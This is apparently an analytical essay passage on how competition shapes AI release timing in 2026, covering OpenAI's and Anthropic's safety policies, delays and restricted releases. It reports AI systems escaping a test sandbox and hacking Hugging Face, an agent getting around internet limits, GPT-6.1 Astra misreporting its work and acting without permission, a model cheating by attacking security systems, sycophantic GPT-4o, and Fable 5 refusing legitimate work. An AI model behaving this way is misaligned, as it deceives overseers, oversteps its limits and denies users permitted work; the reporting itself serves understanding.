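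Anthropic has admitted that deadlines can make evaluations worse. Its first safety policy required a full evaluation at least every three months, and one round finished three days late because staff were still improving the tests. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do.

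This supports one of Hill and Stein's two conditions for competition to lower quality, that less time means worse work, but it isn't evidence of racing because no competitor had imposed that three-month deadline. It also raises concerns about the pace of releases in 2026. A company that launches a model every 29 days can't spend two months testing each one unless the tests overlap. Overlapping tests are reasonable when a new model is a small update, since many of the earlier results will still apply, but riskier when the changes are larger.

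Anthropic has since moved some of its most thorough safety analysis out of the launch schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires periodic Risk Reports on all the company's models as of a given date. These reports must meet a higher standard than the system cards that accompany launches, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving one.

An outside review can arrive much later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The gap of 113 days was more than twice as long as a typical model stays first on the ECI, and Anthropic had launched newer models by the time the review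 came out.

Competition gives developers little reason to shorten a review on this schedule, because they don't delay a launch for it. That also means the review can't stop a launch. If METR had found a serious problem with the July models, customers would already have been using them for months by then.

METR's most prominent complaint in 2026 was about secrecy rather than time. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but competition evidently limits how well outsiders can check a developer's safety claims,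 even when they get all the time they want.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their policies on when a dangerous model may be released, but OpenAI's approach is simpler.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A board committee oversees management's decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

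OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions to any such adjustment. The company must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means stricter than the competitor's. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles these risks.

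Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Experts were divided on the changes, with some still praising the company for publishing its framework voluntarily.

The argument for the exception is that if anyone can already use a competitor's unguarded model to plan an attack, OpenAI prevents little additional harm by restricting its own, and honest customers lose a useful product. A strict rule could then push customers toward the less careful company.

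One problem is that the exception lets the least careful developer set the standard. If three companies have the same clause and a fourth releases a risky model with weak safeguards, all three may relax their own safeguards to just above the fourth's level. They can't push one another below that level as long as each stays stricter than the company it is reacting to.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk has risen, when it has a financial stake in the answer. The duty to announce an adjustment is probably the most useful of the four conditions, since it at least lets other people dispute it. The duty to investigate first should also make the exception a slow way to regain first place, because a month of careful checking would use up more than half of a typical seven-week lead.

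Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards weren't adequate, whatever its competitors did. It then announced a complete rewrite of its policy, which dropped that promise (Anthropic, 2026). One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

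In the version in effect from July 8, 2026, Anthropic reasons that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models. The policy defines these roughly as AI that can replace the company's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

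If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

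The first promise applies only if the lead is large and obvious, and leads on the ECI are usually neither. The second applies only if every serious competitor is careful. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team is only as cautious as the size of its lead allows.

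The question became practical on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that model had probably not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. With a highly capable model apparently on the way, the first promise would depend on whether Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else was close. That seems doubtful, since OpenAI had one of the top two models on the ECI.

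Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a rather negative first impression but stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. In a widely read blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them now trust no developer's voluntary promises.

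Those critics have a point about credibility. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the sacrifice was growing. Other developers can now reasonably expect any similar promise to be withdrawn too, which makes them less likely to slow down in return.

But a promise that nobody expects a company to keep isn't worth much. A conditional promise can also give competitors slightly more reason to take precautions, which an unconditional one can't, because they know that Anthropic will match them. This works only if companies can see what precautions the others are taking, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

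Both policies also assume that falling behind would be very damaging. That is probably true of a pause of a year or more, but the evidence from customers suggests that an extra month of testing would do much less damage. Neither company's argument about competitors is strong enough to rule out waiting that long.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial pressure toward lower standards is "very real" but thinks companies can also push each other to raise them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. By his account, this works best for a company in the lead, so even a safety-minded developer has a reason to want first place. He also writes that Anthropic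 has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The policy leaves Anthropic free to do so again in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026.

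## Why have developers held finished models back?

Before Anthropic's pause, OpenAI had held back two flagship models. It slowed the release of one in August 2026 and cancelled the other in September, while its competitors kept launching models. OpenAI cited safety concerns both times, though it had other reasons to wait.

### The Astra delay

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well, for the models OpenAI planned to release next. This included some of the training for a model called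 Astra, which had played no part in the hack.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models "High" at most.

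OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model rated Critical during development as well as before release, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI could not have continued developing such a model without those safeguards unless it broke or rewrote its published rule.

OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company also told the White House the release would be late. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

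Part of that delay will recur with every new model, because OpenAI now monitors training. Automated detectors check every token that its most capable models produce in training with tools, and pass anything suspicious to larger systems. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it checks. On a fixed amount of hardware, six weeks of inference would take just over seven. The real slowdown should be smaller, because training also involves computation that needs no monitoring. A competitor that doesn't monitor its training avoids this delay.

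The hack itself cost comparatively little. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate it. The worked examples assume that first place is worth $1 million a day, so this equals four to 15 days in first place.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that the model was Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

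OpenAI never published an original launch date for Astra, so it is hard to say how long the company held the finished model back. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. Some of the testing would have happened anyway, which makes the true delay shorter, but the July pause may already have pushed Astra back. Sam Altman said on September 1 that OpenAI had finished training Astra some time earlier and had slowed down the models after it, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026).

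Without the delay, OpenAI would probably have held first place on the ECI for up to 27 more days. Anthropic's Fable 5 led in August with about 162 points, and Astra scored 166. OpenAI also risked missing first place altogether. Given a 90-day half-life for leads, the chance that another company releases a better model within 27 days is about 19%. Anthropic came close when it launched Fable 5.1, which scored 164, two days before Astra.

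On the Artificial Analysis index, the delay seems to have cost OpenAI nothing. Willison (2026) quotes the launch score as 61, five points below Fable 5.1. 第一财经 reports that Fable 5.1 had gained four points on Fable 5, which puts the older model at about 62. So Astra would have been second or lower in August too. (Artificial Analysis revised its tests later in September, and Astra then drew level with Fable 5.1.)

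Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's safety tests, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the last few weeks of waiting. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI gave no figures for Astra as it stood on August 7, and it credits part of the improvement to work that had been going on for a long time.

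### Anthropic's case against pausing

Anthropic took the opposite position during the Astra delay. On August 14 it published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. In terms of the stopping rule, it thought waiting longer would reduce expected harm only a little, because its safeguards already contained the danger.

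The same report gave some reasons to doubt this. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in part of its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes that admission, which concerned an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell.

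The argument also depends on Anthropic running its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that it had not applied its bioweapon filters to conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. This doesn't refute the August argument, because the gap concerned biological weapons rather than misalignment, and contractors rather than the public. But it is a large gap for a company whose case against pausing rests on safeguards.

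Anthropic's practice moved closer to OpenAI's within weeks. Anthropic announced that it had paused development of high-risk reinforcement learning environments. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared this to OpenAI's pause and thought recent incidents had probably forced the decision, 第一财经 reports. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

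Anthropic led the ECI in August, ahead of OpenAI. If companies that are behind take more risks, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, OpenAI should have been the one arguing against a pause. One episode can't settle whether companies behave this way, particularly since OpenAI had just had the more alarming incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

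A newer incident, on September 20, also contributed. An agent in a training environment got around the limits on its internet access. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run, losing whatever it had achieved, and start a new one with more work on alignment. Customers could still use ChatGPT and the API throughout.

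Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI cancelled a finished or nearly finished model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and that it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing hard tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

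The second fault is closely related to the model's main selling point. Jain told the Associated Press that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers pay for an agent that doesn't give up when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are deliberate safeguards. Training a model to be more persistent can therefore raise its score while making it less safe.

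News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought OpenAI might still release it later. OpenAI instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better flagship, depending on the day it would have launched.

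Customers still got some new products. The price comparison in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) shows that OpenAI had released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% lower per token than the flagship it replaced, and reported that it scored 5.2 points higher on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

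The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI's ranking less than the August delay did. GPT-6 Astra still led the ECI in September, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced another OpenAI model at the top and mainly helped OpenAI defend its lead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have made it harder for Anthropic to catch up. The cancellation may also have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn.

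### A model that OpenAI could not take back

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model without supervision and train away its safeguards. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it was about to publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2.

Days before the planned launch of OpenAI's open-weight model, Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research on the model, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Altman likewise wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV, *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*). OpenAI had already delayed the launch once,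 from earlier in the summer.

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, 2025, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, it trained a version for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous others could make the model. It concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High threshold for dangerous capabilities.

Under the stopping rule, a developer should test a model for longer if it will publish the model than if it will host it. Suppose a fault does the same damage every day until it is fixed. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the fault two weeks after launch, the fault does two weeks of damage. If the model is published and people keep using faulty copies until 16 weeks after launch, the damage is eight times as large. In the earlier example, each doubling of expected harm adds two weeks to the best testing period, so an eightfold increase,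 which is three doublings, adds six weeks.

This case supports the claim that irreversible harm justifies delay, but OpenAI gave up little by waiting. The Verge had reported that the model would roughly match o3-mini, which was by then well behind the frontier, so it had no chance of taking first place. Anyone would be able to run it for free, and OpenAI stood to earn little from it directly.

### The price of releasing too early

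Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers could get around the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model on July 1.

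Anthropic suspended general access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which is 39% of a typical seven-week lead. The model led the ECI for about 85 days, so Anthropic lost about 22% of its actual time in first place. The suspension was the first time a government had caused a developer to suspend general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

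If Anthropic had found the weakness before launch and needed the same 18 days to fix it and satisfy the government, it would have launched on June 27. Customers would have had the model four days sooner than July 1 but would have missed the three days before the suspension. Launching early and being forced to stop therefore left the model on sale for only about one day less than waiting would have.

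The order did more harm in other ways. Anthropic could not know on June 12 whether it would last three weeks or a year, whereas a company that delays its own launch can choose when to end the delay. Customers who had started to build on Fable 5 also lost it without warning, and some were unhappy with the model when it returned. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

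Anthropic disputes that it released a dangerous model. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it says government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were very strong. It had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. If this account is right, a few more weeks of internal testing might have changed nothing, and Anthropic instead needed the government to agree beforehand on how serious a bypass had to be to matter. Anthropic has since offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards.

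The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a clearer example of a release with a fault that the developer should have caught. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because it made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. This behaviour could reinforce a person's doubts, anger or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI wrote on May 2 that the new version had done well in automated tests and that users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured flattery, and the company trusted the test and trial results over the testers' impressions. It traced the problem partly to new training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may favour agreeable answers. OpenAI promised to treat this kind of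 behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence was people's judgement.

Another month of the same tests would not have found the fault. The stopping rule assumes that each day of testing reduces expected harm, which is false if nobody is testing for what goes wrong. We cannot blame a race for first place either, because OpenAI already led the ECI with o3 and the GPT-4o update would not have beaten that score. Rankings based on votes could still encourage the same mistake, because they also reward answers that people like.

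### Who has a reason to wait?

Developers most often say they held a model back because it might harm other people. This reason applies to any company with a sufficiently dangerous model, and by 2026 at least OpenAI and Anthropic had one. How much it influences a launch date depends on the company, because the developer bears only part of the harm. OpenAI had a written rule that applied to Astra, but a competitor with an equally capable model and no such rule could have launched it on August 7 without explaining the decision to anyone.

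Legal liability makes developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, and it can also make rushing a release more expensive. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, the claim means that lawyers can use a launch schedule as evidence, which may put developers with a record of rushing at greater legal risk than those without one.

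This pressure is strongest on companies that have money to lose and sell directly to the public in countries where customers can sue. It is weaker on a developer that publishes its weights from abroad and has no contract with their users. Government orders also affect developers unevenly. The June controls named two Anthropic models but left weaker models from other companies on sale, although Anthropic says those models could do the same thing.

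Customers give developers a reason to fix some faults but not others. An agent that misreports its own work is a bad product because the customer has to check everything it does. Any company that sells agents to businesses would have had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, even if it didn't care about safety. This supports the objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all.

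Astra's cybersecurity abilities, by contrast, posed little danger to the typical paying customer, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards against them would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A developer that thought only about customer satisfaction would have released Astra sooner and with fewer restrictions. Trust therefore doesn't explain the August delay well, unless customers worry about the company's reputation as much as about the product.

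Staff can also force a delay, since a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had already lost several senior people, including its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and its chief futurist. Axios doesn't give their reasons for leaving, so Freedman's claim is plausible but untested. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and ignoring them a few weeks after those departures would have risked more resignations.

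The risk that employees will quit over a rushed launch mostly affects companies that recruited people by promising to be careful, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. A developer whose employees joined for other reasons has less to fear, and could even gain researchers who leave its rivals because they want to move faster.

Employees and investors can also object to a product unrelated to frontier capabilities. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexually explicit chatbot mode after both groups raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. OpenAI had already delayed the feature. Launching it would not have improved the company's place in any ranking, which made the decision easier.

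### Is safety a convenient explanation?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. OpenAI got some of this publicity from Astra. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Altman presents the extra safety work as part of the launch, saying "we think you'll find it worth the wait". The company also advertised the model's perfect score on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, the ability that had delayed its release.

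GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation much less well. The day before its annual developer conference, where it might have announced the model, OpenAI admitted that the model was more deceptive than the last one. A company looking for an excuse could have blamed ordinary technical problems, which would have been less embarrassing. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump that same day, and OpenAI may have welcomed a chance to look responsible. Nobody outside the company has published tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its faults are known only from OpenAI's description.

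Developers may also hold finished models back because they are short of computing power. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. In the same week, Altman told staff that the company might agree to slow development if other developers did too. The headline shows that Siddiqui is suspicious of OpenAI's motives.

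But the timing makes it less likely that a hardware shortage caused the August delay. If OpenAI had been waiting for enough hardware, it should have had enough at launch, but it ran short about a week later. The shortage more likely meant that OpenAI gave up less by waiting, because it could not have served everyone who wanted Astra in August either.

This is harder to judge for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI replaced it with a model that did more work for less money, which is what a company short of computing power would want. If GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive to run, its safety problems may only have settled a decision that was already close. OpenAI hasn't published the model's running costs.

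Anthropic seems to have had a similar hardware shortage in the summer. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. After a deadline, which Anthropic extended following complaints, they were to pay for it separately. A developer with spare hardware gives up more revenue for each week it waits. This reason for waiting therefore applies only to companies that are short of hardware, and only until new data centres open.

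A planned share listing can give a developer reason to delay a model or to release it sooner. A serious accident shortly before the sale would frighten investors, but so might a competitor with a better model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic called for a pause in AI development in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and outside observers connected the filing with the call.

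Anthropic's actions around its listing are at least as informative as its statements. It launched Fable 5 in June, after the reported filing, and Fable 5.2 in the autumn. It paused general releases of new advanced models only on November 30, by which time it had raised $81 billion from its share sale. This order would make sense for a company that wanted a strong product to show investors and could afford to be patient afterward. It would also make sense if the danger grew over the year, and Anthropic had announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Companies that are already listed, such as Google and Meta, don't have a single date to plan around, though a bad launch can still hurt their share price.

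OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model has also drawn suspicion, but safety is a more likely explanation than competition. On the day Altman announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, a strong competing model. OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model so that it wouldn't look weak by comparison. However, three weeks is not long enough to train a much better model, and OpenAI did publish the results of its extra misuse tests.

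In these cases the dangers seem to have been real, and a company would not spend money on such safety work as a pretext. But OpenAI never had to give up a large and certain advantage. Astra still took first place on the ECI, GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced another OpenAI model, and gpt-oss was not a contender for first place. These delays are good evidence that a frontier developer will wait several weeks when it loses fairly little by waiting, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if another month of testing meant losing most of its customers.

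Altman doesn't seem to think a short delay has such consequences. 第一财经 reports that in an interview from around the time of the Astra launch, he admitted OpenAI had missed an opportunity in coding because of its priorities. He added that falling behind at any one stage is not a disaster, because a company can catch up with a better model. Anthropic led in coding at the time, so he had an obvious reason to say this, but he had also just delayed Astra, which suggests he meant it.

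## Can a developer keep its lead without a general release?

Developers have options between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. The usual argument about delay leaves these out by treating release as a single event, with no revenue before it and full public access after it. In 2026 Anthropic announced a model two months before the public could use anything like it. Later, Anthropic and OpenAI each sold the public a restricted version of a model and gave the full version to selected customers. A developer can also use an unreleased model for its own research.

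### Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it had no plans for a general release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block its most dangerous output. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that could use the model to defend their systems, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor. Over 40 other organisations that look after important software got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5.

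Anthropic published a system card and benchmark scores for a model it wasn't selling, along with technical accounts of some of the flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old bug that let attackers crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for flaws that nobody had fixed yet, which lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

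The partners found the model useful. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 that Mozilla had fixed after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6. An elite human researcher could have found any of them, but such researchers are scarce and slow. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

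These counts exaggerate how much better the model was, because the partners were also searching much harder than before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the free usage could explain part of the jump. In curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI found a clearer advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in this area, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

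Anthropic got no "best model" title for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI listed an early version of the model in its June data without an ECI score, and OpenAI held first place throughout April and May. Fable 5's score allows a rough estimate of the lead Anthropic gave up, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had matched Fable 5's score, a general release on April 7 would have put Anthropic first for 16 days on the June scores, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out. On the September scores, which place Fable 5 slightly above GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic would have led for all 63 days before it launched Fable 5.

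Investors noticed the model without a ranking. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March after Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). This suggests that investors believed the model was powerful, but the fall in other companies' shares did not bring Anthropic any revenue.

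It is harder to tell whether ordinary customers gave Anthropic any credit for a model they couldn't buy. In the meantime, Anthropic released newer models they could use, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) estimates that Anthropic added over $65 billion of annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. It led the ECI for only about the last ten weeks of that period. Anthropic was therefore able to grow without leading the ECI, and two more months without the lead probably didn't cost it much.

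### Selling two versions of one model

Releasing the model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 let Anthropic sell it to the public while keeping its most dangerous abilities for approved organisations. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5 requests for cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, and send the requests they flag to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

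On June 2, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. On June 9, it called its safeguards "robust enough". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because on June 2 Anthropic had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it admitted that Fable 5's were imprecise. It had wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

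A developer in a hurry can launch early without testing less by using cruder safeguards that block many harmless requests, then refining them later. The main downside for customers is that the model refuses some of their legitimate work, and the developer loses business if they go elsewhere.

The safeguards did little harm to Fable 5's overall ranking. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an evaluation company, gave the model 75.1% on its overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.9% when every refusal counted as a failure. But on a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. A developer can therefore restrict a model heavily in a few fields and still advertise it as the best, as long as the ranking contains few questions from those fields.

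Some of the drawbacks don't appear in scores. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. Microsoft removed the model from an internal tool because the policy broke Microsoft's data rules, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have meant handing over its secret questions.

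Overcautious models can also send customers to competitors. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. When those models refused, Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model.

The restricted version can win back some of these customers. Forlini writes that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and its new chief revenue officer has made them a priority. In August, days after announcing Astra's delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Many of them had been running into refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, the US government was among the testers who got Astra's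 strongest cyber functions. Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals in October.

Customers who have to wait for access may resent it, and TechRadar reports that Altman apologised for Astra's staggered rollout. Problems with the general version can also disrupt access to the restricted one. When the US government acted in June over a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 as well, although its users were approved organisations that had no need for a bypass.

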